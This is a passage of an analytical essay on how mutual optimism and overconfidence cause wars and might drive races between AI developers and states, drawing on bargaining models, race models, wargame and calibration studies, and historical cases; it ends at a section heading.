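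Countries can fight even when they are pessimistic about war. In another example, every country would prefer an equal split to a war against an average opponent. But suppose each expects its opponent to attack unless that opponent is vulnerable. A country that isn't vulnerable then reasons that holding back can preserve peace only if its opponent is vulnerable. It would beat such an opponent 65% of the time, so it attacks. War breaks out in eight of the nine possible pairings. The same countries could also have stayed at peace if they had expected peace from each other. Each side's expectation that the other will attack is enough to cause war without overconfidence, as it can be enough to cause racing when rivals fear falling behind.

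### Disagreement without different information

The models discussed so far all assume a common prior, so none includes overconfidence in the ordinary sense. Their optimists have seen encouraging evidence and interpreted it correctly. An overconfident rival would still disagree with its opponent after both had seen all the evidence.

A small change to the dice game shows the difference. Suppose Alice and Bob are each convinced, without any evidence, that the rules award ties to them. Each knows what the other believes and thinks it is wrong. The earlier reasoning still eliminates fours and fives, but it no longer eliminates sixes. If both roll a six, each expects to win, and they play. Showing each other the dice wouldn't help, because they agree on the numbers but disagree about who wins a tie. Similarly, two governments might agree on the size of their armies while each believes that its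 own soldiers are braver.

Smith and Stam (2006) defend a model of war in which two nations bargain while holding different priors about which of them would win if they fought to a decisive finish. In the model, this difference is one of the basic causes of war. The economist Muhamet Yildiz has studied bargaining without a common prior more generally. Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, concede that such models are mathematically consistent but reject Smith and Stam's reasons for abandoning the usual assumption that both sides share a prior.

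The objection has some force, because a theorist who can give the two sides any beliefs can explain almost any war. In their 2007 paper, Fey and Ramsay prove that a model with different priors and perfect reasoning can be translated into one with a common prior and faulty reasoning, and vice versa. They call the choice largely a matter of taste but prefer to model the faulty reasoning, because different priors by themselves don't explain where the disagreement came from. In the case of overconfidence, though, psychology can supply part of that explanation. If people tend to overrate their own side, we have reason to expect priors to differ in a particular direction.

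In the earlier example of a proposer choosing between offers of $65 and $15, suppose the true chance of a strong opponent is 80%. An accurate proposer offers $65 and avoids war. An overconfident proposer who thinks the chance is 30% offers $15 and gets a war 80% of the time. Fey and Ramsay found that greater optimism makes war less likely when it is accurate. A proposer whose optimism is mistaken, however, risks the low offer when the opponent is likely to reject it.

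Overconfidence also undermines the inference that keeps Alice and Bob from playing. A rational player treats the other's willingness to play as a warning. But as Slantchev and Tarar note, someone who believes the opponent can't see the obvious truth learns nothing from the opponent's willingness to fight. So a failure to settle may require each rival to have both a high opinion of itself and too low an opinion of the other's judgment to treat it as evidence.

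### Which model fits an AI race

An AI developer does not need its rival's consent to race. This makes the 2007 theorem a poor guide, because it assumes that either side can secure a settlement by asking for one. Models in which either side can start a war alone are much closer to the AI case. If their results apply to it, a single rival that believes racing is worth more to it than its guaranteed share is enough to create a risk of racing, however realistic the others are.

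More rivals make a race more likely. If each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of being confident enough to race, there is a 41% chance that at least one will be. The others may then have to race too or accept a loser's outcome, so a race among all five doesn't show that all five were overconfident.

The others could instead offer the confident developer a larger share. In the earlier 1,000-unit example, a rival that was 99% sure of winning would still settle for 933 units. But this approach faces Fearon's problem, because a developer that says it is far ahead may believe it or may be bargaining for more. Proving its lead could reveal the methods that put it ahead.

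Starting alone is also more tempting in an AI race than in the war models. An attack puts both countries at war, but when one developer breaks an agreement to hold back, the other may continue to hold back for months. A developer with a 50% chance in an open race might therefore expect a much better chance from a head start. With logarithmic utility and an even split of the 1,000 units, the threshold for racing was 90%, so a developer that expects a 92% chance from a secret head start would take it. That estimate could be accurate, or the developer could be overestimating how long it can keep the secret and how much the lead is worth.

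Secrecy also weakens the inferences that restrain rational players. War is public, so when a country doesn't attack, its rivals learn something about its strength. A laboratory can train a model without announcing it, so a rival that appears to be holding back may be weak, content with its share or already racing.

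## What fighting and racing reveal about who is stronger

Blainey also claims that wars usually end when the two nations come to agree on their relative strength. Battles bring about that agreement because a government can dismiss an enemy's boasts as bluff more easily than it can dismiss the loss of an army. If he is right, fighting gradually corrects the optimism that started the war, and mutual optimism in a technology race might also fade after a few clear results.

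### Two optimists and a series of battles

Suppose A and B are each 80% sure of being the stronger side. The stronger side wins any single battle 70% of the time and would win a war fought to the finish. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability based on new evidence, both sides should multiply the odds that A is stronger by 7/3 each time A wins a battle and divide them by 7/3 each time A loses.

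A and B each start with odds of 4 to 1 in their own favor. After A wins the first battle, its odds rise to 28 to 3, or 90%, while B's odds in its own favor fall to 12 to 7, or 63%.

| Battles A has won in a row | A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of its chance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 160% |
| 1 | 90% | 63% | 153% |
| 2 | 96% | 42% | 138% |
| 3 | 98% | 24% | 122% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 5% | 105% |

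Now suppose, as in Fearon's example, that they are fighting over $100 and that further fighting would cost each of them $20. They can settle once their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 140%, because their disagreement is then worth no more than the $40 that fighting on would cost them together. This happens when A is two battles ahead. A then demands at least $76 and B at least $22, although B still gives itself a 42% chance of winning.

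How long the two sides fight before settling depends heavily on how much a single battle reveals. If the stronger side wins only 55% of battles, one side has to get eight ahead before they can settle, which takes 53 battles on average, compared with three or four in the first case. In both cases, the weaker side gets far enough ahead first about one time in six. The two sides' beliefs then converge without becoming accurate, and the settlement favors the weaker side.

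### Bargaining while fighting

Slantchev built a model of this process in 2003, in which states fight and bargain at the same time and learn from both. Although a state can make a misleading offer but cannot fake the result of a battle, states in the model learn more from offers than from battles, because a strong state rejects terms that a weak one would accept. The war ends when the states have little left to learn from fighting, usually well before either is sure of defeat.

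It also matters whether a state is uncertain about the balance of power or about the costs of fighting. The political scientist Robert Powell separated wars that arise from each kind of uncertainty in a 2004 model that lets a state make several offers with no meaningful time passing between them. *Words of War* (Min 2025) identifies this feature of the model as new.

Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), draw the same distinction for every possible bargaining procedure. If states are unsure only about each other's costs of war, some procedures avoid war altogether. If they are unsure about each other's strength and the costs of war are low, every procedure that relies on voluntary agreement leaves some chance of war, unless an outsider subsidizes peace. Overconfidence about winning falls under the second case because it is a mistake about strength. Fey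 and Ramsay also mention a model of Slantchev's in which fully informed states fight anyway, so battles can't end the war by correcting mistaken beliefs.

### When battles lead to talks

Min tested the connection between battles and talks with daily data on 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, which included 189 periods of negotiation. Min calls negotiations sincere when the parties want an agreement, even if they fail to reach one. Min finds that talks were more likely to be sincere the more clearly recent battles had favored one side.

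Min finds that distinct battlefield trends predict negotiations much better than stagnation does. This conflicts with a leading idea in conflict resolution, the political scientist William Zartman's "ripeness" theory, which holds that the time for talks comes when both sides are stuck in a painful stalemate. In principle, a long stalemate should be informative too, since it suggests that the two sides are evenly matched. Either leaders don't draw that conclusion or it doesn't move them to talk. In *Painful Words*, a study of the Korean War, where armistice talks dragged on for two years, Min (2022) argues that, to show resolve, negotiators become obstinate during hard, indecisive fighting.

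Battlefield results are less closely tied to negotiations when outsiders push for peace. Asking for talks can make a government look weak, so governments left to themselves tend to wait until the direction of the war is clear. Pressure from international organizations and other states, which has grown since 1945, makes talking less embarrassing and refusing more damaging. Governments then negotiate more often, regardless of how the fighting has gone, and sometimes only to gain time.

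Negotiating to gain time can work. Of the negotiations studied in *Words of War*, 143 failed to end the war. Min compares the 60 days before and after each of these and finds that the fighting tended to shift in favor of the side that had been attacked, which had used the pause to mobilize. The shift was largest after the first failed talks of a war. A company or country that is behind in a technology race could use negotiations over a pause in the same way, so the leader has a reason to refuse talks even if it judges the odds accurately.

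These findings fit the theory that battles correct beliefs, but they don't prove it. Min's data cover battles and talks, not beliefs, and a losing government may ask for terms because it is running out of soldiers rather than because it has changed its mind about the odds. Battle results also often differed from other evidence of strength. On the last day of a war, the gap between the attacker's share of battles won and its share of the two sides' material capabilities averaged 32 percentage points. Min suggests that the standard index of capabilities may be a poor predictor, or that the costs of fighting lead states to accept terms out of line with their resources. Under either explanation, a government that wanted to stay optimistic could often have found a measure that supported its optimism.

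### Model releases as tests of strength

Outsiders can judge AI developers' relative strength without a fight, by comparing the models they release. Two releases by Chinese companies changed policymakers' minds in Washington.

When the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, some experts thought American AI was at least three years ahead, according to Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* The estimated lead then shrank to months, most notably when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. In July 2026, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 within days of a new model from Alibaba. The lead now seemed to be a matter of weeks, which Chow reports surprised many in Washington. (Alibaba owns the *South China Morning Post*, which published the article.)

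R1 was strong evidence against a lead of several years, but weaker evidence about who would reach the next major capability first. Chow describes China's strategy as "fast following", and repeating something that others have shown to be possible is easier than doing it first. Kimi K3 added evidence that R1 had not been a fluke, especially as a second company released a strong model at almost the same time. But a rival that always arrives a few weeks later may still be repeating what others did first.

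Neither release revealed what American companies had built but not yet released. A public model shows the least that its developer can do. Suppose the best Chinese model appears three weeks after an equally good American one, but the American company held its model back for four months and the Chinese company for one. The real gap is then almost four months. If the Chinese company held its model back for longer than the American company did, it might be ahead. Capability indexes can reduce the noise in comparisons of public models, but they can't measure a model that nobody outside the company has tested.

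According to the simplest version of the mutual optimism argument, these surprises should have made a settlement more attractive to the United States, because its chance of winning outright had fallen. Chow lists three questions that Washington faced afterward, all about how to compete: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, and how to get other countries to adopt American technology. A single news report can't show that nobody considered a settlement, but this one suggests that learning a rival is close doesn't automatically calm a race.

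### Whether finding out calms a race

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) explains why such news could make a race more dangerous. In its model, two states with different research capabilities compete to build a powerful technology. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and each unit of safety reduces its performance by one unit. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the technology has a 70% chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins both states. Winning is worth 1, disaster 0, and losing to a rival that avoids disaster 1 − η, where η measures enmity. At an enmity of 0.9, losing is worth only 0.1, which is nearly as bad as disaster.

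The model compares three conditions: the states know neither capability, only their own, or both. It generalizes an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in which the state with the better performance always wins. In that special case, when the states know both capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the resulting risk of disaster.

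| Leader's advantage in capability | Risk at enmity 0.5 | Risk at enmity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 89% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 44% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% |

A state with a large lead can be careful and still win. If the lead is small, a rival can overtake by cutting safety, so the leader cuts safety too. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that if enmity is high, a race is more dangerous when all the states know one another's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

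Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this result depends on how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. Revealing capabilities makes rivals compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but sacrifice safety to win if they discover that they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only when small differences in performance largely determine who wins. In their plotted example, the switch comes when a performance advantage of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and an advantage of 0.5 gives 95%. When luck matters more than that, public information about capabilities is safer than private information. It is always at least as safe for rivals to know no one's capability, including their own, as to know only their own.

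The states in this model have accurate beliefs about whatever they can't observe, so studying overconfidence requires a small extension. In the earlier case where the better performer always wins and enmity is 0.9, suppose the leader is ahead by 0.1 but thinks it is ahead by 0.5. It chooses a safety level of 0.56, when an accurate leader would choose 0.11. If the laggard notices the mistake, it can win with a safety level just under 0.46, for a 54% risk of disaster. Correcting the leader's mistake would raise the risk to 89%. The rivals have no option to settle, so better information can only change how recklessly they race. Overconfidence might therefore make this kind of race slightly safer, even though it would wreck a negotiation.

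The paper's historical cases are less tidy than its model. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and showed the United States that a rival it had underestimated was ahead. President Eisenhower, who had given speed a low priority, then accelerated the American program, which launched a satellite four months later. This fits the prediction that learning that a rival is close intensifies a race.

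The "missile gap" fits less well. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting of factories "turning out missiles like sausages." By 1961 the United States had learned that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, compared with 40 American ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the American buildup might not have happened if capabilities had been public. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after discovering that it was ahead.

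### Seeing a rival stop

Rivals can also learn whether the other side is holding back, which is different from learning how strong it is. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance a technology at the same speed. Going further raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and a firm that stops can't start again. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of danger, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too.

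Slow detection can undo this. If one of the paper's examples uses years as its unit of time, the chance of disaster while the firms keep going is 63% a year. Both firms racing forever then becomes a possible equilibrium when a stop takes more than 15 years to detect on average, so slow detection alone is a fairly weak obstacle in this example. Distrust is a much bigger one. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop:

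- If detection takes more than about 2.3 years on average, the firms can still both stop immediately, although they may also race forever.
- If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, they always race forever, because each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped.
- If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first can be worthwhile, because a rational rival will soon follow.

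A moderate improvement in monitoring can therefore make things worse before a larger one makes them better.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when firms that can change speed at any time will hold themselves to the pace of safety research. Rivals see a firm's internal models only when it deploys them, so they discover a secret speed-up after a delay. When the risk of catastrophe is low, firms won't cooperate however short the delay, and when it is high enough, they can cooperate however long the delay. At intermediate levels of risk, they can cooperate only if the delay is short enough. If safety research advances at half the firms' top speed and deployment takes a year, a firm that secretly speeds up can gain the equivalent of six months of full-speed work before its rival finds out.

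R1 and Kimi K3 were evidence that American companies' Chinese rivals were strong, but they were little evidence of whether those rivals would slow down if the Americans did. In these models of racing, knowing whether a rival would slow down is more useful than knowing how strong it is.

### Why beliefs may not converge in time

The two optimists at the start of this section gave a defeat as much weight as a victory. Suppose each instead treats a defeat as half as informative as a victory, perhaps blaming it on bad luck. A now has to win five battles in a row, rather than two, before they can settle. After an even split of four battles, rivals who weighed victories and defeats equally would be back where they started, each 80% sure of winning. These two would each be 90% sure, so the fighting would have widened their disagreement. Officials could interpret model releases the same way, crediting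 a rival's good model to copying and blaming their own side's disappointing one on bad timing.

Relative strength also changes faster in a technology race than in most wars. A release shows what a developer could do when it finished training that model, and by the time others have tested it, either side may have made further progress. Old results then lose their value as evidence, and a rival can reasonably say that its next model will be different.

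Finally, rivals need several results to learn who is stronger, and one of those results may decide the contest. In the original example, if each battle has a 10% chance of ending the war, the two sides reach the point where they can settle before the war ends about 71% of the time. If the chance is 30%, they do so only 36% of the time. AI developers who expect one breakthrough to give the winner a decisive lead are closer to the 30% case, or beyond it. The company that makes the breakthrough may also have good reasons not to announce it.

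## Wargame experiments and calibration tests of security officials

If rivals may not have time to learn who is stronger, their initial confidence matters a great deal. Historians usually have to infer that confidence from speeches and memoirs, and they can't rerun a crisis with a less confident leader. Experimenters can at least ask people how well they expect to do and then see whether they attack.

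### Confidence and attack in a wargame

For *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), Johnson, McDermott and colleagues recruited 200 players and obtained complete data from 186. The players acted in pairs as leaders of countries in a dispute over diamonds. Each player predicted where they would rank among all 200, with 1 the best. Accurate predictions would have averaged about 100, but the players' predictions averaged 72. Men put themselves at 57 on average and women at 94.

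A player's rank implies a chance of beating a random opponent. Someone who ranks 72nd will beat 128 of the other 199 players, or 64%. The average man's prediction implies a 72% chance, and the average woman's implies 53%. If two average men each expected to beat the other with a 72% chance, their estimates would add up to 144%. In the earlier example of rivals dividing 1,000 units, a 72% chance is just enough for an actor with square-root utility to race rather than accept an even split. An actor with logarithmic utility would need 90%.

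The players who expected to do best tended to do worse than the others, which makes it hard to argue that they made high predictions because they knew they were good at such games. The men's overplacement is a little surprising, because Moore and Healy found that people usually rank themselves too low on hard tasks, and few of the players had probably had much practice at running a country in a crisis. Perhaps the men didn't expect the game to be hard, which would fit with the drop in their confidence after they played.

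Players who attacked without provocation had ranked themselves higher than players who didn't. If confidence and attacks were unrelated, a difference at least this large would still appear about one time in twenty (p = 0.049), so the result barely meets the conventional threshold for significance, p < 0.05. The difference was not significant among men alone or among women alone.

Men were both more confident and more likely to attack, which could by itself produce the overall link between confidence and attacking. Suppose 60 men all rank themselves 57th and 40 women all rank themselves 94th, and that 30% of the men and 10% of the women attack (these attack rates are invented). The attackers' average self-ranking is then 64 and everyone else's is 74, although confidence has no effect on anyone's decision.

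Confidence may still matter. Dividing the players by sex leaves fewer in each group, so a real link becomes harder to detect. And if men attack more partly because they are more confident, comparing men only with other men hides some of the effect. Still, these results are weak evidence that overconfidence causes attacks, much weaker than the evidence that the men were overconfident. Some players might have predicted a high rank because they already planned to attack. A better test would change people's confidence at random, for instance by telling some of them that they had done brilliantly in a practice round.

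### A follow-up with imaginary crises

One weakness of the wargame was that players may have attacked simply because they were trying to win a game. *Dead Certain* (Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up by much the same team, avoided this problem. The researchers asked 130 men at a Californian university how they would respond as US president to three crises: a hijacked airliner, a Taliban resurgence in Afghanistan, and a possible coup against a socialist leader in Latin America. In each case the men could give way, negotiate or use force, and they rated from 0 to 10 how likely their chosen policy was to succeed.

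More confident participants chose more aggressive policies. The correlation was 0.19, which is modest but unlikely to be chance. Much of it seems to reflect politics, since Republicans were both more confident and more aggressive than Democrats, and the correlation within each party was close to zero. Among the 33 independents, it was 0.33. Confidence still predicted aggression when the researchers controlled for where people placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, but the link was only marginally significant when they controlled for party instead, using only Republicans and Democrats.

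As Johnson and colleagues acknowledge, this experiment measured confidence rather than overconfidence, because the scenario was imaginary and nobody can say whether storming the airliner would have worked. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because participants rated a policy they had chosen themselves and may have talked themselves into confidence about a risky choice. General optimism about everyday life did not predict aggression, so if confidence matters here, it is confidence in a particular plan.

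The 2006 team also suspected that testosterone might explain overconfidence. Players with higher levels expected to do better, but this was not true among men alone or women alone, so some other difference between the sexes could explain the correlation. Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, gave 1,000 men either testosterone or a placebo. The hormone had no detectable effect on how much risk they took or whether they chose to compete for pay. The trial did not measure confidence and tested only a single dose, so it can't rule out a simple hormonal explanation of racing, but it makes one less plausible.

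McDermott, one of the wargame's designers, has since applied its result to AI. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (McDermott 2026) argues that conflict becomes more likely when both sides think their technology is superior, since each expects to win and at least one must be wrong. The bargaining models support this argument better than the wargame does, because in them a higher estimate of one's own chances always makes fighting or racing more attractive. Neither experiment can show how strongly such estimates influence real people compared with their politics or temperament.

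### What officials think they know

National security professionals may be better judges than students. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested 1,894 of them who were attending military colleges in Canada, Norway and the United States, or the college NATO runs for its members and partners. They came from more than 40 countries, and nearly three quarters were serving military officers. In most classes over 90% took part, so the results don't just describe people who like taking tests.

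Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spent more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. The resulting 63,130 judgments were enough for Friedman to measure calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities matched how often the statements turned out to be true.

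The officials' confidence matched their accuracy poorly. Statements they rated 90% likely were true 58% of the time, and even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The table compares their numerical answers with those of 775 paid online workers, who took the same survey as one class of officials, and those of volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament with different questions.

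| Stated probability | True for officials | True for online workers | True for volunteer forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

Friedman also gave each official a Brier score, the average squared gap between their estimates and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68% of them did worse than 0.25. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their excess certainty raised their scores by more than their knowledge lowered them. Being less certain about every answer would have improved the scores of 96% of the officials.

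This is overprecision, not evidence that officials overrate their own side. The questions covered topics such as military spending and oil exports, where most officials had no side to favor. Friedman uses "overconfidence" to mean too much certainty, and distinguishes this from overestimating one's abilities.

The distinction matters because the officials were too certain in both directions. Statements they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. An official with logarithmic utility who put the chance of winning the race for the 1,000 units at 10%, when it was really 32%, would accept a settlement of 2 units instead of holding out for 9. An official who wrongly put the chance at 90% would demand 501, as in the earlier example.

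Officials in the survey did show one bias with a consistent direction. They tended to believe whichever statement they were asked about. For example, Friedman asked some officials, chosen at random, how likely it was that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and asked others the same question with the names reversed. The two average answers should add up to about 100%. Across 280 such questions, the total averaged 110%, and it was above 100% for 244 of them. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or that they lean toward agreement.

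In a race, the effect of this bias would depend heavily on how officials phrased the question. If officials in two evenly matched countries each asked, "What are the chances that we win?", an error of this size would give an average answer of 55%. The two estimates would add up to 110%, and the extra 10 points would rule out a deal between risk-neutral rivals if the total cost of racing were less than a tenth of the prize, but would make little difference to strongly risk-averse ones. If both asked, "What are the chances that they beat us?", the same bias would make each side too pessimistic. Friedman therefore links this bias to exaggerated threats as well as to mutual optimism.

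### Two minutes of training

Friedman also tested whether a warning would help. A random group of 689 officials first read a short text, which took two minutes on average. It explained that earlier participants had been far too certain and that nearly all of them would have scored better if they had been less certain. The officials who read it had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who did not.

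That is a good improvement for two minutes of training, although the trained officials still did worse than if they had answered 50% throughout. About 91% of the improvement came from expressing less certainty. On average, the gap between their answers and 50% shrank from 28 percentage points to 23. They didn't become much better at telling true statements from false ones.

Even that could matter for a decision about racing. If the warning shrank every estimate in the same proportion, an official who would have said 90% would say about 83%. With logarithmic utility, the smallest share of the 1,000 units that the official would accept would fall from 501 to roughly 300, so an even split would be easily acceptable. But officials answered immediately after reading the warning and had no stake in their answers. The effect would probably be weaker months later on a minister who has publicly promised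 to win.

### Why intelligence forecasts looked so different

An earlier study of real intelligence work found underconfidence instead. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 Canadian government analysts and their managers made over about six years. The analysts gave numerical probabilities for their forecasts in internal versions of their reports, and outside experts judged what had happened.

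If we count any forecast above 50% as a prediction that the event would happen, 94% of the forecasts were right. The average Brier score was 0.074. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, since they were right more often than their probabilities implied. The researchers found that the best correction raised forecasts of 75% to 90%, and forecasts of 90% to 100%.

Friedman advises that when officials think something is likely, they should treat its chances as closer to 60% than 90%. For the Canadian forecasts, this would have made many useful predictions almost as uninformative as coin flips. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns against this kind of mistake. Intelligence agencies that tell everyone to beware of overconfidence, without checking which way their analysts err, may just make those analysts too cautious.

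The Canadian analysts might have had easier questions. For example, one of their forecasts was that two countries were very unlikely to start an offensive war within six months, which is true of most pairs of countries. The main analysis also excluded about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were ambiguous, but scoring these as partly right or wrong raised the average Brier score only to 0.090. Mandel and Barnes also found more underconfidence on the harder forecasts, which is hard to explain if the questions were simply too easy.

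A better explanation is the way the analysts worked. They wrote about regions they knew well, consulted colleagues, and had to defend each forecast to a manager, who had the final say. They were also more underconfident about questions that mattered more to policymakers, as one would expect if they worried about being proved wrong. Friedman's officials answered someone else's questions quickly and didn't have to defend their answers. Friedman suggests that intuitive overconfidence is common and that organizations can curb it, or even overcorrect for it.

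If so, the two studies describe different stages of a decision. A government's written assessment of a rival's AI program might be cautious while the president relies on instinct. Neither study measured how people judge their own country's chances in a contest. The Canadian analysts were expected to be neutral about policy and covered mostly foreign subjects.

Schub's *Are You Certain?* connects overprecision to war more directly, using declassified documents about Cold War crises involving the United States. Schub argues that certainty about an opponent's military helps keep the peace when the evidence warrants it, but not when it results from overprecision. Schub finds this error most likely when leaders have no combat experience, or when the officials who run diplomacy are excluded from estimating an opponent's strength. This fits the view that assessments improve when the people making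 them have to answer to others with different knowledge.

### How overconfidence could pay

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2011) offers an explanation for why experience and natural selection haven't eliminated overconfidence, even though it leads people to fight contests they should expect to lose. In the paper's model, two individuals can each claim a resource. Neither knows for certain how strong the other is, and each claims the resource only if it believes it is stronger. If only one claims the resource, that one gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger takes the resource. Overconfidence spreads in this model when the resource is valuable enough relative to the harm from fighting.

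To see why, suppose the resource is worth $100, fighting costs each side $20, and the other side makes a claim half the time. Someone with only a 30% chance of winning a fight can expect

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 100 − 20) = $55

from making a claim, and nothing from holding back. An individual who accurately believes it is weaker will hold back and get nothing. An individual who wrongly believes it is stronger will claim the resource and do well on average, because half the time nobody contests it.

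The mistaken belief is useful in this model only because the decision rule is bad. An individual that judged its strength accurately and maximized expected value would also make the claim, even knowing that it would probably lose a fight. The model helps explain why overconfidence might evolve in creatures that follow the rule "fight if you think you are stronger", but it doesn't show that a government that can calculate the expected value of its options would benefit from misjudging its chances.

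*Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) reports a similar result from a computer simulation that normally starts with 50 states on a grid of 900 provinces. In each round, every state collects resources from its provinces and considers attacking the neighbor it is most likely to beat. It attacks if it estimates its chance of winning at above 50%. The winner of a war takes one province from the loser.

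Each state multiplies its own strength by a confidence factor when deciding whether to attack, but the factor doesn't affect who wins. A state with 100 units of resources and a factor of 1.5 will attack a neighbor with 120 units, because it thinks it has 150. Other states see its true strength, so it can't bluff them. Overconfident states therefore fight extra wars against stronger opponents, yet they came to dominate, though states with extremely high confidence did badly. The researchers tried 162 combinations of settings with no extra penalty for fighting, and in every one the typical surviving state overestimated its strength, on average by about 60%.

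Johnson and colleagues attribute this partly to what they call the lottery effect. Overconfident states fight more wars, and although many are destroyed, a few win several in a row and become large enough to dominate. Overconfident states also tend to attack weak neighbors at the same time as other states do, which forces the victims to divide their defenses. In the simulation, no comparable defensive alliances formed.

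The simulation's results also depend on the chance of winning that states require before they attack. If they wait for odds much better than even, accurate states pass up many wars they would probably win, and overconfident states gain the territory instead. Strongly risk-averse rivals do wait for such odds. The actor with logarithmic utility, for example, turns down a race unless its chance of winning is at least 90%. Refusing is correct by that actor's own values, but survival in the simulation depends on territory, however much a state's leaders value a secure half. Competition might therefore favor rivals who overrate themselves, even if accurate beliefs would leave them better off by their own standards.

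### When losing could be catastrophic

Neither model fits a race that could end in catastrophe. If fighting costs each side $200 in the earlier example, the individual with a 30% chance of winning loses $35 on average by making a claim. Even one who is certain to win a fight only breaks even, because half of its claims lead to a fight that costs more than the resource is worth. In Johnson and colleagues' simulation, the advantage of overconfidence also shrinks as the costs of fighting rise. They point out that a larger prize can offset this, and the prize in an AI race may be enormous, but it has no value to a rival who doesn't survive the race.

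The lottery effect also needs many players. Suppose each gamble has an 80% chance of doubling a state's size and a 20% chance of destroying it. After ten gambles, about 11% of states survive, each 1,024 times its original size. If 100 states gamble, we should expect about 11 giants and 89 destroyed states. If only three AI developers take the same gambles, there is a 71% chance that none of them survives.

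The simulation also has no equivalent of a guaranteed share. States that stay at peace keep what they have and collect their usual income, but they can't agree to divide the gains from a war without fighting it. In Johnson and Fowler's model, a resource that neither side claims goes to nobody. Boldness should do well in both cases because holding back earns little. An overconfident rival has far more to lose by refusing a reliable settlement that would make both sides a thousand times richer.

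A disaster that ruined everyone would not select for caution, because the cautious would perish along with the reckless. Until then, smaller contests can keep rewarding boldness. In *Dead Certain*, Johnson and colleagues suggest that people evolved to be confident in fights where confidence helped them, and remain so now that wars do far more damage. Something similar can happen within one career. McDermott cites the political scientist Stephen Rosen's argument that tyrants are especially prone to overconfidence because boldness helped them gain power, which taught them to trust their instincts. Leaders would also be a biased sample of people who take risks, since those whose early risks ended badly rarely end up running a country.

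## Overconfidence in the historical record of wars

Scholars have looked for signs of overconfidence in the speeches, letters and war plans of leaders who took their countries to war. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera makes the most sweeping claim, arguing in *Causes of War* (1999) that someone was too optimistic about relative military strength before every major war since 1740.

### A survey of thirty wars

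Van Evera surveyed thirty wars, from the Peloponnesian War to the Gulf War of 1991, and compared what leaders and officers predicted with what happened. Some misjudged the relative strength of the two armies. In 1870 the French army issued its officers maps of Prussia but none of France, and Prussian troops were soon besieging Paris. Others misjudged the enemy's will to fight, as Soviet leaders did in 1939 when they expected Finland to surrender after a single shot. Others were wrong about allies, as Denmark was in 1864 when it resisted Prussia and Austria partly because it hoped for British help that never came.

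Sometimes both sides were confident. In 1792 French revolutionaries thought the Prussian and Austrian monarchies were close to collapse, while Prussian and Austrian leaders could hardly imagine a citizen army standing up to professionals. One Prussian leader advised officers not to buy too many horses because he expected the war to be over by autumn.

The claim is weaker than it sounds because it requires only "some" false optimism, and a historian can probably find someone who was too optimistic in any large army. Before the Mexican War of 1846, for example, a Mexican officer boasted that his cavalry could break American infantry formations with the lasso. His boast shows that he was overconfident, but it is little evidence of what the Mexican government expected.

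A bigger problem is that Van Evera looked mainly at wars. To know whether false optimism causes them, we also need to know how common it is when war doesn't happen. Suppose that 20 out of 100 crises end in war and that false optimism precedes all 20. If it is also present in 8 of the 80 peaceful crises, then war follows 71% of optimistic crises, and optimism is a powerful warning sign. If it is present in 72 of the 80, war follows only 22% of optimistic crises, barely more than the 20% for all crises.

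Van Evera acknowledges not measuring peacetime optimism systematically, but judges from a general reading of history that it is much rarer than optimism on the eve of war. In Van Evera's view, the usual peacetime mistake is to overrate the opponent, as in several mistaken arms-race scares. This impression may be right, but Van Evera tests only three of the book's five hypotheses with detailed case studies, and the one about false optimism isn't among them. The gap matters because Van Evera considers false optimism the only one of the book's five causes of war that is common in reality, and thinks the other four, such as easy conquest, exist mostly in leaders' imaginations.

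### Two wars and two escapes

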